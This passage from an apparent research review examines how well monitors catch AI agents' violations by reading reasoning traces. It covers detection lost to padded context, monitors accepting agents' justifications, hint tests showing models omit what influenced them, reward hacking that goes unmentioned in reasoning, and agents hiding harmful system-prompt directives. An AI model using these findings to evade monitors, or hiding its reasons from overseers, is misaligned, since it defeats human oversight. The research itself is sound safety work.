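A trace may also make a monitor less accurate simply by lengthening the record. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, note that records of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went past 100,000. They took records in which an agent did something subtly dangerous and inserted 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the dangerous action. The monitors, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original records.

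The dangerous action was the same in both versions, so the added text must have caused the extra misses. Where the text appeared also mattered. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the original record and 100,000 after it, the detection rate of a monitor that did not reason before answering fell to 5%. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did much better. Periodic reminders to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious cases, but not with subtle ones that had harmless text on both sides.

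Martin and Roger adjusted the monitors' instructions to keep false alarms below 2% on clean records, but did not measure the rate precisely. Their comparisons of one monitor at different lengths are therefore more reliable than their comparisons between monitors.

The problem also occurs outside monitoring. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report on 18 language models, found that performance became increasingly unreliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. But models differ a great deal. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Developers therefore need to test their own monitor at the lengths it will read, because an average over several monitors may not reflect how any one of them performs.

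Length is a less likely cause when records are short. A few hundred words of reasoning would still leave the billing record far below the lengths in *Classifier Context Rot*. OpenAI also found that longer traces made models easier to monitor, so additional text can help when it contains evidence. To separate the effect of length from the effect of content, testers can pad the log with uninformative text of the same length as the trace.

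### The monitor does not extract evidence from the reasoning

The reasoning may contain evidence that a monitor cannot use. One sign of this would be that another method detects violations during the same reasoning far better than the monitor does.

Raghav (2026) made such a comparison in October in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One agent held a secret, such as a code for releasing software, that its operator had forbidden it to share. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes refused throughout and sometimes gave in. Each time the first agent was about to reply or use a tool, several detectors scored how likely its next output was to contain the secret.

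Two of the detectors were text monitors that read the reasoning the target had just written. The third was a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. At each token, the network produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it has learned, adds the results together and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that calls that leak the secret tend to score higher than other calls. Raghav's reasoning probe calculates a score at every token of the reasoning and keeps the highest.

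For the target model gpt-oss-20b, the results were:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model for yes-or-no questions | Text, including the current reasoning | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | Text, including the current reasoning | 0.36 |
| Reasoning probe | Activations during the current reasoning | 0.93 |

Raghav compared each leaking call only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round. Leaks tended to come early, so otherwise a detector could have scored well just by rating early rounds as risky. The probe ranked the leaking call higher in 93% of comparisons. GPT-5-nano did so in only 36%, worse than guessing, so it tended to rate leaks as safer than refusals. On new episodes, the probe's AUROC was still 0.91. At its chosen threshold, it caught 14 of 26 leaks and flagged 2.4% of calls in episodes where the target never gave in.

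Several of Raghav's other results weaken the case that the gap between 0.93 and 0.60 came from evidence in the reasoning that the text monitors missed. Unlike the text monitors, the probe was trained on labelled leaks. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same calls reached 0.86 from the text available before the target wrote its current reasoning. A probe that read only newly arrived messages and tool results reached 0.93, so much of the signal may have come from what the target had just read.

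The probe scores also depended little on the operator's rule. When Raghav replayed leaking calls under a rule that allowed sharing, the median score did not change. The scores reflected a coming disclosure, whether or not it broke the rule.

The comparison is good evidence that untrained text monitors can miss a signal that training would reveal, but much weaker evidence that the signal was in the wording of the trace. A fairer way to test for that would be to give a trained text classifier exactly the reasoning that the monitors read. If the classifier did well, the text must have contained usable evidence.

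*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) urges similar caution. It used 200 tasks about security flaws in code to train probes to detect whether a model's reasoning included key steps. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but their advantage over text classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model. The paper concludes that the content of the reasoning can be recovered, but this does not establish that the written reasoning produced the answer.

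A simpler check is to give the same text to a stronger monitor. If it catches more, the weaker monitor was overlooking evidence; otherwise, the trace may omit what influenced the agent. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6-luna raised two versions of the paper's detection score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In one task, where the violation involved bias about a model's identity, the stronger monitor didn't catch more violations because the traces rarely discussed the bias.

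### Comparing altered versions of the same record

Testers can check all four explanations with the same set of violations and clean records. They give one monitor several versions of each record, changing only what accompanies the log. Each version needs its own threshold, so that the false alarm rate is the same across versions.

The table uses the British miss rates of 19% without the trace and 51% with it as reference points.

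| What the monitor reads with the log | If it misses about 19% | If it misses about 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text as long as the trace | Length does not explain the loss, so something in the trace's content does | Length alone could explain the loss |
| A plain summary of the trace | The length or wording of the full trace did the harm, or the summary left out the misleading part | The content misleads even in a short, plain form |
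| The trace with its justifications removed | The justifications caused the loss | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in stated conclusions or length |

If a summary brought the miss rate clearly below 19%, that would mean the trace contained useful evidence that the monitor had failed to extract from the full text. To check whether the monitor follows the agent's conclusions, testers can also run a version of the trace with the agent's claims of success removed. They should try it both with and without the final report, because the report may repeat those claims.

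In an invented example, the monitor misses 19% of violations with the log alone, 26% with neutral text added, 31% with the trace minus its justifications, and 51% with the full trace. The added length then accounts for about 7 points of the increase, and removing the justifications lowers the miss rate by 20 points. If the monitor misses 14% with the summary, the trace also contained some evidence that helped once somebody stated it plainly. Real effects may not add up so neatly, because a monitor that handles long records poorly might rely more on the agent's own account. With only 100 violations, the 7-point difference could also be due to chance.

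Neutral text for the altered versions is harder to find than it sounds. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges, used a plausible but wrong document of equal length as a control, and that document raised false positives from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Reasoning borrowed from another agent's session could have a similar effect, since the monitor might treat the mismatch as suspicious. Routine software documentation is probably safer. Testers should split it up and insert it where the passages of reasoning were, because the effect of added text depends on its position.

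The summary's writer should restate what the agent wrote without assessing it, and should not know which records contain violations. Otherwise the writer might spot the violation and report that "the agent entered the expected amount by hand to pass the test", which would be doing the monitor's job. Whoever removes the justifications should not know which records contain violations either, and should make similar cuts to clean records so that the monitor can't learn anything from the gaps. Another version of the trace, with an equal amount of other text removed, would show whether the cuts helped only by making it shorter.

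### Reading the monitor's own explanation

Before running new comparisons, testers can read what the monitor wrote about the violations it missed. *Back to Basics* (2026) sorts misses into four groups:

- **Non-detection:** the monitor never considers the harmful behaviour.
- **Partial detection:** it picks up only part of the behaviour.
- **Rationalisation:** it accepts a false, harmless interpretation.
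- **Calibration error:** it recognises the problem but gives too low a score.

Many rationalisations would point towards accepted justifications, while non-detection fits length or unextracted evidence better. Many calibration errors would suggest starting with the threshold.

These explanations are only clues, because a monitor can be wrong about why it reached its verdict. In the physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues presented a false answer as correct, and the monitors newly flagged sound traces in 199 cases. In 165 of those, their explanations cited a step in the reasoning as the fault, although the reasoning had not changed. Anyone who relied on these explanations would have looked for an error in the physics.

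A successful remedy does not identify the cause either. In *Back to Basics*, giving monitors hints about potentially suspicious actions corrected 24% of non-detections, 21% of partial detections, 23% of rationalisations and 32% of calibration errors. Because the hints corrected some failures of all four kinds, a developer who saw detection improve after adding them would still not know which kind had been most common.

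### Which explanations fit the British result

In the British test, justifications, stated conclusions and additional length all entered the record together, so the two miss rates cannot separate their effects.

The results count against the idea that the monitor did worse only because it overlooked useful evidence in the trace. Such a monitor would still have had the log, so it should have kept missing about 19% of violations. Overlooking evidence can explain why the trace brought no benefit, but something else must have raised the miss rate to 51%. For the same reason, traces that omit what influenced the agent cannot explain the rise by themselves.

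Results for each record would allow a rough first analysis without running the monitor again. If most of the violations it missed only when the reasoning was added were in the records with the longest traces, length would be a more likely cause. But harder tasks may produce both longer traces and subtler violations, so this pattern would not prove that length was the cause. Testing the monitor on altered versions of the same records avoids that problem because the violation stays the same.

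Until someone runs that comparison, the best guess is probably that the monitor is misled because it accepts the model's justifications. The evidence for this explanation comes from monitors reading agents' reasoning about their work. The best evidence on stated conclusions comes from physics answers that testers had presented as correct, and the clearest evidence on length involves hundreds of thousands of added tokens. If the British traces were that long, length would be just as plausible an explanation.

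## Testing whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced it

Reasoning traces sometimes leave out what influenced a model's answer. These omissions alone can't explain the British result, but they limit how much any monitor can gain from reading traces. Researchers use hint tests to measure how often omissions occur. They normally can't know what led a model to its answer, so in these tests they plant an influence themselves.

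### How a hint test works

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a clue that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Read the traces from those cases and count how many mention the clue.

Suppose a model answers C to a medical question, then switches to A when the tester adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours A. The tester counts the influence as disclosed if the reasoning trace cites the professor's opinion as settling a close call, and as undisclosed if the trace discusses only the patient's symptoms. If the model still answers C, the tester excludes the case, because nothing shows that the added sentence had any effect.

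The disclosure rate is the share of the remaining traces that mention the clue. Many papers call it the faithfulness rate. In an invented test, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each:

| What happens when the tester adds the clue | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 700 |
| The answer moves to the hinted option | 240 |
| The answer moves to one of the other two options | 60 |

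Of the 240 traces that end at the hinted option, 96 mention the clue, so the raw disclosure rate is 40%.

Some of those 240 answers would have moved anyway, because a model often answers differently when it gets the same question twice. The 60 moves to unhinted options give an idea of how many. If chance moves spread evenly, about 30 went to each of the two unhinted options, and about 30 more would have landed on the hinted option without any help from the clue. That leaves 210 moves that the clue probably caused. If the traces from the chance moves don't mention the clue, the corrected rate is 96 ÷ 210, or 46%. For questions with *k* options, the calculation is:

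corrected rate = traces that mention the clue ÷ (moves to the hinted option − moves to other options ÷ (*k* − 2))

The correction is accurate only if chance moves spread evenly. When the clue is correct and the model's first answer was wrong, a second attempt may reach the right answer without the clue's help. If 100 of the 240 moves happened this way, the clue caused only 140, and the disclosure rate is 69%.

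In 2025, the evaluator METR raised the problem of guessing in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose whole-number answers a model has little chance of guessing. They also kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. An easier precaution is to ask each question several times without the clue and count how often the model picks the hinted option.

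### Anthropic's six hints

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and in others the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used questions from two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. Their hints were of six kinds:

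- the opinion of a user or an expert
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a visual pattern that singles out one option
- an answer in the data attached to the question
- grading code that gives away the expected answer
- an answer that supposedly came from unauthorised access to a system

According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. So in three out of four such cases, a person reading Claude's reasoning would not have learned about the hint.

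The Anthropic researchers also tested whether further training, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, would increase disclosure. Disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off. Some improvement might be expected, since a model that relies on its written reasoning to get answers right is more likely to write out the important steps.

In the reward-hacking experiment, reinforcement learning made the model use hints more often to earn reward without solving the problem. Its reasoning mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of the cases where it used them. This is the most worrying result for a developer who plans to monitor reasoning traces during training. The hints gave away the answer directly, though, so the model didn't need to write out any reasoning to use them.

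Traces that didn't mention the hint also tended to be longer, so the model is unlikely to have left it out merely to be brief. It may have used the extra text to argue for the hinted answer. Young found no consistent relation between length and disclosure, but compared typical lengths between models, which doesn't test whether one model writes more when it omits a hint.

### Why disclosure rates differ between tests

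The figures of 25% and 39% are not fixed properties of the two models. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where one of the five text hints moved the answer to the hinted option, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic paper. According to Young, the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have been running a different version of the model, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. METR, by contrast, repeated Anthropic's original test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error.

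The choice of judge alone can greatly change the result. Young scored every case twice. In one scoring, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The other used a search for telltale words, and three models voted on the cases where the search found none.

| Hint | Cases | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
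| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in attached data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A trace that reads "The professor says A, but I should work it out" contains the right words, so the search counts it as disclosure. A judge that looks for dependence may not count it if the rest of the trace reaches A by an independent argument. Neither rule is wrong, but they measure different things. A mere mention may be enough to prompt a monitor to look more closely, but it isn't enough to support a claim that the trace explains the answer.

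Young's rates don't correct for chance moves, so they may be somewhat too low. Comparing the models is probably more informative than looking at the absolute figures, and it gives little support to the idea that size determines disclosure. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

A rough word search found acknowledgments of the hint in the traces in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answers in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. This is good evidence that a trace can contain information missing from the output, even when disclosure is far from complete.

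### Disclosure in newer models

Anthropic has moved away from hint tests in its reporting. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, which made the test less informative. In September 2025 its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had no viable test devoted to faithfulness. The older tests relied on mild misbehaviour that the newer models seldom showed.

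Disclosure is hard to measure when a model rarely uses the hints. If a hint changes only 10 answers in 1,000, a disclosure rate of 40% is based on just 10 traces, four of which mention the hint. METR had the same problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time unless the prompt encouraged it to use them.

But newer Claude models, including models released after those reports, still follow hints. They follow wrong hints less often than correct ones and disclose the wrong ones more often. A test built only from wrong hints could therefore overstate how often a model discloses the hints it follows. Testers can use harder questions to collect more cases in which a correct hint changes the answer, because this can only happen when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly.

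Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports another measure, "unfaithful thinking", which Anthropic scored in about 4,100 automated investigations. The term means behaviour in the trace that would come as an important surprise to someone who had seen only the output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

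This measure compares the trace with the answer, while a hint test compares the trace with a known influence. A model that followed a hint but mentioned it in neither the trace nor the answer could score well on Anthropic's measure. A model can also score badly because it is more candid in its trace than in its answer. When system prompts pushed Mythos 5.1 to assert conspiracy theories, it wrote in its trace that the claims were false, then asserted them in its answer.

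In the same audit, Anthropic also scored motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that suits its task and would reach a different one if the task were different. This measure is closer to a hint test. It can show that a reason did not drive the conclusion, even when the trace states that reason clearly. Mythos 5.1 showed less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5, the model whose justifications UK AISI questioned after the incident in its cyber tests.

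Outside Anthropic, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models from six families. For each model, Dhoot calculated the share of questions on which the model followed a simple hint without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

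These figures combine how often a model follows a hint with how often its reasoning fails to mention the hint when it does. A developer would want to know these rates separately. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the group for failing to mention the ones it followed. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of failing to mention them but was only moderately likely to follow a hint. A model that seldom follows hints can still be a poor candidate for monitoring if its reasoning rarely shows when it does.

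There is no single current disclosure rate to compare with the 25% and 39% from 2025, because the newer studies use different hints, judges and corrections. For many recent models, outside testers also see only a summary of the trace, so a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full trace.

### When a model has to write in order to use the clue

The hints described so far give away the answer. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing about it, so we may learn little about harder kinds of misbehaviour from the hint's absence in the trace. A task that takes long planning should leave more of the model's reasoning in the text, according to the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues.

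Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact from reasoning that a model needs to reach the answer. They compared simple hints with complex ones that the model had to work out.

One of the complex hints in Dhoot's replication numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter whose value is (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the value of C. A model that worked through this hint in writing would leave the letter values and the sum in its trace.

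Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed simple hints without disclosing them. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted option about as often as they did with no hint. When they did follow a complex hint, they worked through it openly.

Dhoot found the same pattern in the wider group of models. The rate at which models followed complex hints without disclosing it stayed close to the no-hint baseline, exceeding it by at most 5 percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. Dhoot used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this restriction roughly halved how often the model appeared to follow complex hints, which suggests that much of the apparent hint-following came from questions it couldn't solve.

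The rates may be low because models can't use a complex hint without writing down the working, or because they are less inclined to follow one. Dhoot acknowledges that the first experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second experiment used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. To measure how much each model depended on written reasoning, Dhoot took its accuracy at decoding the hint when it could reason first and subtracted its accuracy when it had to decode the hint immediately. Most of the models could do multi-digit multiplication only with written working, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without. Developers who say that a task forces a model to write out its reasoning therefore have to specify which model they mean.

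Models often wrote out the working even when they could have done without it. Across all combinations of model and task, they left out the hint in at most 30% of the cases where they followed it, and this rate had little or no correlation with how much they needed to write. If models disclosed hints only when they had to write, we would expect them to leave out the hint often wherever they could decode it at once. Their habit of writing out the working anyway is good for monitoring, but it is less secure than a need to write would be, because a later change in training could remove it.

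METR's study provides the most evidence on clues that require written reasoning. Its researchers wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles hidden in emails or notes about code changes. They measured how likely each model was to work out a clue without written reasoning, and classed the clue as requiring it if the probability was 1% or less. The mathematics problems were too hard for the models to solve without a clue, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue.

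METR scored the traces by two definitions. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace, while the relaxed one only required the trace to show every major step in working out the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This trace fails the strict definition because it gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because it contains the whole calculation.

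Models were often unfaithful by the strict definition, even with complex clues. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 traces where the clue required written reasoning, and it thought it might have mislabeled all three.

The number is impressively low, but two features of the study may have helped keep it low. METR used a prompt designed to make the models use clues reliably, which may also have encouraged them to mention the clues. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, read the traces first, and people reviewed only the ones it marked as unfaithful, so any unfaithful trace the judge passed would be missing from the count.

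METR also had another instance of o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. This detector missed 0.7% of the traces in which the model used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it didn't. Even when the clue was so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to use it, the detector caught its use 99% of the time on average.

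So a trace can reveal an influence that it doesn't mention. If a model reaches the answer to a very hard problem without a proper derivation, the gap is obvious. Such gaps may be less common in agents' work, because there is often more than one reasonable way to do a task. The choice of problems may also have helped the detector, because the clue cases used problems that the model had always failed, while the clean cases used problems that it had solved at least once.

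Even if a model has to write out its reasoning for difficult tasks, that gives little protection against simple violations. In the billing example, an agent needs hardly any written reasoning to add a line for one invoice. The protection may also shrink as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Harmful and harmless instructions

Hint tests mostly use influences that are slightly improper at worst. Shi, Tifft and Xing examined whether disclosure changes when the influence is harmful in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The two prompts in each pair shared a topic and a user question, but one contained a harmless instruction and the other a harmful one. In an investment example, the harmless instruction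 was to favour diversified retirement funds, and the harmful one was to push the user towards a portfolio of a few shares.

Every prompt also told the model not to refer to its instructions. The researchers ran each prompt four times on eight open-weight models and used a word search to find traces that referred to the instructions anyway. On 120 labelled traces, the search raised no false alarms but found only 72.3% of the disclosures, so the true rates are probably higher than these:

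| Model | Disclosure, harmless instruction | Disclosure, harmful instruction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 43.4% | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.2% | 47.2% | +13.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 40.5% | +5.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.1% | 37.1% | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 7.5% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 99.8% | −0.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0% | 7.8% | −3.2 |

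Shi and colleagues class the first five models as selective, with an average difference of 8.2 points. However, only the two smaller Qwen models show a clear difference across all tasks after a correction for testing eight models. For MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the difference is clear only in a subset that excludes topics such as finance and security, whose ordinary vocabulary can produce matches in the word search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 disclosed most instructions of both kinds, and GLM-5.1 disclosed few of either.

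The pattern held more widely when an AI monitor read the traces for meaning. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the trace, rated how suspicious it was and tried to reconstruct any hidden instruction. The researchers compared these ratings with its ratings of traces from prompts that had no hidden instruction. For all eight models, the monitor distinguished traces from prompts with harmful instructions from these controls better than it did those from prompts with harmless ones.

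The monitor could often work out the instruction from traces that did not refer to it explicitly. It named the specific target of the harmful instruction in 82.1% of the traces where the word search had found nothing. On traces from prompts with no hidden instruction, a guess matched the target only 11.7% of the time. On matched cases, the monitor identified the target more often from the trace (80.6%) than from the final answer alone (58.2%).

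Counting explicit mentions can be very misleading, as the results for GLM-5.1 show. Its reasoning mentioned the instructions less often than most other models' reasoning did, and it mentioned harmful instructions less often than harmless ones. Yet the AI monitor found a larger gap between harmful and harmless instructions for GLM-5.1 than for any other model. A reader who considered what the reasoning was leading to could see the harmful instructions quite easily.

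The harmful instructions also clashed with the expert role that the prompt assigned to the model, for example by having a security specialist recommend weak security. This clash, rather than the harm, may have made them visible. Shi and colleagues added instructions that were harmful but suited the role, and others that were harmless but clashed with it. When they analysed both factors together, the clash predicted how suspicious the trace looked, while harm had no clear effect. The advantage for monitors may therefore not extend to every harmful instruction.

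Results from hint tests suggest something similar. In Young's table, Claude Sonnet 4 found more disclosure of hints involving unauthorised access or leaked grading than of hints involving an expert's opinion or the model's earlier answer. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models seem more likely to mention an influence that looks out of place. If so, disclosure rates from ordinary hints may underestimate how often a trace would mention something alarming.

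Anthropic's reward-hacking result is a reason for caution, because the model exploited hints and almost never mentioned them. In the work by Shi and colleagues, the instruction was in the prompt, so the model could react to it in its reasoning. A tendency learned in training may not produce such a reaction. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the evidence their monitor used would still appear in that case.

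### Omission by the model and misjudgement by the monitor

A trace that leaves out the hint is not thereby proven false in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A network computes many things in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a sequence of words, so it will omit some influences even if everything it states is accurate.

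In experiments on questions that require several steps of reasoning, many of the reasoning traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. For some models, more than half were. Models also mentioned the hints much more often when they had larger reasoning budgets. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models leave out hints because of a fixed tendency to conceal. The reason for an omission matters less for monitoring, because the information is missing either way.

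A hint test also contains no monitor and usually no violation, since following a professor's opinion, for example, breaks no rule. Even if the disclosure rate were 100%, a monitor could still fail to recognise misconduct described in the trace, because it might accept the agent's justification.

A monitor can also catch an influence that the model doesn't disclose. METR's detector caught clue use in traces that never acknowledged the clue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reconstructed instructions that the word search had missed. A disclosure rate of 25% therefore does not imply a miss rate of 75%, because the monitor may find other evidence in the trace or the action log.

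In a hint test, the researchers know what influenced the model because they planted it. When a monitor misses a real violation, nobody knows in advance what influenced the agent. An investigator has to establish what the agent did and search the record for evidence of why. Only then can the investigator decide whether the reasoning trace left something out or the monitor misjudged what was there.

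## Sorting violations by where the evidence lies

Whether reading the model's reasoning helps a monitor depends largely on where the evidence of a violation is. Most earlier studies found that it helps. OpenAI compared monitoring the reasoning with monitoring the actions. METR instead added the reasoning to the log, as the British test did, and its monitors caught more violations.

### In the actions, in the reasoning, or in both together

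Some violations are clear from the actions alone. If a company forbids its agent to delete customer records and the log contains a command that deletes 400 of them, a monitor can detect the violation without reading the trace, though the trace might explain why the agent did it.

Other violations can be seen only in the reasoning. For example, a company forbids its agent to consider age when ranking job applicants. The log contains the applications and a ranking that a fair reader could have produced, but in the reasoning trace the agent wrote, "She is 58 and may retire soon, so fifth place."

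A monitor can detect a third group of violations only by comparing the trace with the log. For example, an agent must report a firm's monthly costs and label any estimates. In the trace, it writes, "The March page is too blurred to read, so I'll use 4,200 for now." That is allowed if the report labels the figure as an estimate. The log shows that the agent opened the scanned invoices and reported 4,200 as the confirmed cost for March, which looks normal without the trace.

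An action-only monitor can catch the deletion. If the log contains no sign of the other two violations, the monitor will flag those cases no more often than it flags clean records. A monitor that reads only the trace could catch the age discrimination but would probably miss the false cost report. Since the actions are enough to catch the deletion, also giving the monitor the trace can at best confirm its verdict and at worst lead it to miss the violation.

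The sorting depends partly on the monitor. In the billing example, a strong monitor might work out from the log that invoice 1047 is the one in the test and what the new line is for, while a weaker one might need the sentence in the trace. Testers can sort violations by running the same monitor on the log alone, the trace alone and both together, with the same false alarm rate each time. If the monitor catches a violation only when it has both, the violation belongs in the third group. Violations it never catches remain unsorted.

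Benchmarks differ in their mix of violations. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) found that action-only monitoring performed close to chance on the SHADE-Arena benchmark but gave a useful signal on the related CUA-SHADE-Arena, where low-level commands expose the risky act.

### OpenAI's comparisons

Early in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it could not. The result covers one type of misbehaviour, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

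In December 2025, OpenAI published a much broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The agents included its own o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, along with three models from other developers. The evaluations were of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
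- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the result that testers can check reliably, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

The outcome-property tests are the closest to the British test. The other two kinds test whether a monitor can tell why a model acted or how it reached an answer, and the evidence for that is usually in the reasoning. For example, an action-only monitor that sees just a numerical answer is unlikely to identify the theorem the model used to reach it. Part of the advantage OpenAI found in reading the reasoning therefore comes from its choice of tests.

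OpenAI scored the monitors with g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. It is the same as their product:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags a random share *p* of all records scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the agent might have shown the behaviour anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, described how OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The effect of the change is

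effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

where *p*₁ is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the change, and *p*₀ is the share without it. If a hinted answer appears in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. Dividing this by *p*₁ gives two-thirds, so the hint probably accounts for about 12 of the 18 answers. The intervention score uses this ratio, because it would be unfair to expect a monitor to attribute the other six answers to the hint.

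The original scoring kept every problem where the measured effect was above zero. When a hint has no real effect, chance puts about half of the measurements above zero, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. In one set of tests for sandbagging, this made a model appear to become harder to monitor late in training. Guan and colleagues corrected the problem by using 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect was real and the rest to calculate the score. After the correction, too few problems in the later stages showed a real effect for the score to be reliable.

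In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs. OpenAI described most leading reasoning models as fairly monitorable. But scores were very low on Scruples, a set of tests that examines whether a monitor can detect reasoning about flattering the user. An average over all the tests would partly hide that weakness.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model with more time to reason could be nearly as capable as a larger model that reasoned briefly, and easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes, and the slight loss of capability, a "monitorability tax".

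OpenAI also tried to get more reasoning to monitor by asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. Monitors did better when they read the agent's reasoning in response, especially if the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time. Reading just the follow-up answers helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

More capable monitors generally did better, and so did reasoning monitors given more time to think. With o4-mini as the agent, extra thinking time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. A weak or hurried monitor may therefore get much less from a trace than a strong one.

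Some of OpenAI's tests involve harmless behaviour, so it is unclear how well those tests predict real failures. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* has the same limitation because it studied only harmless behaviour. The models it studied had at most 31 billion parameters.

### METR's test with a second task

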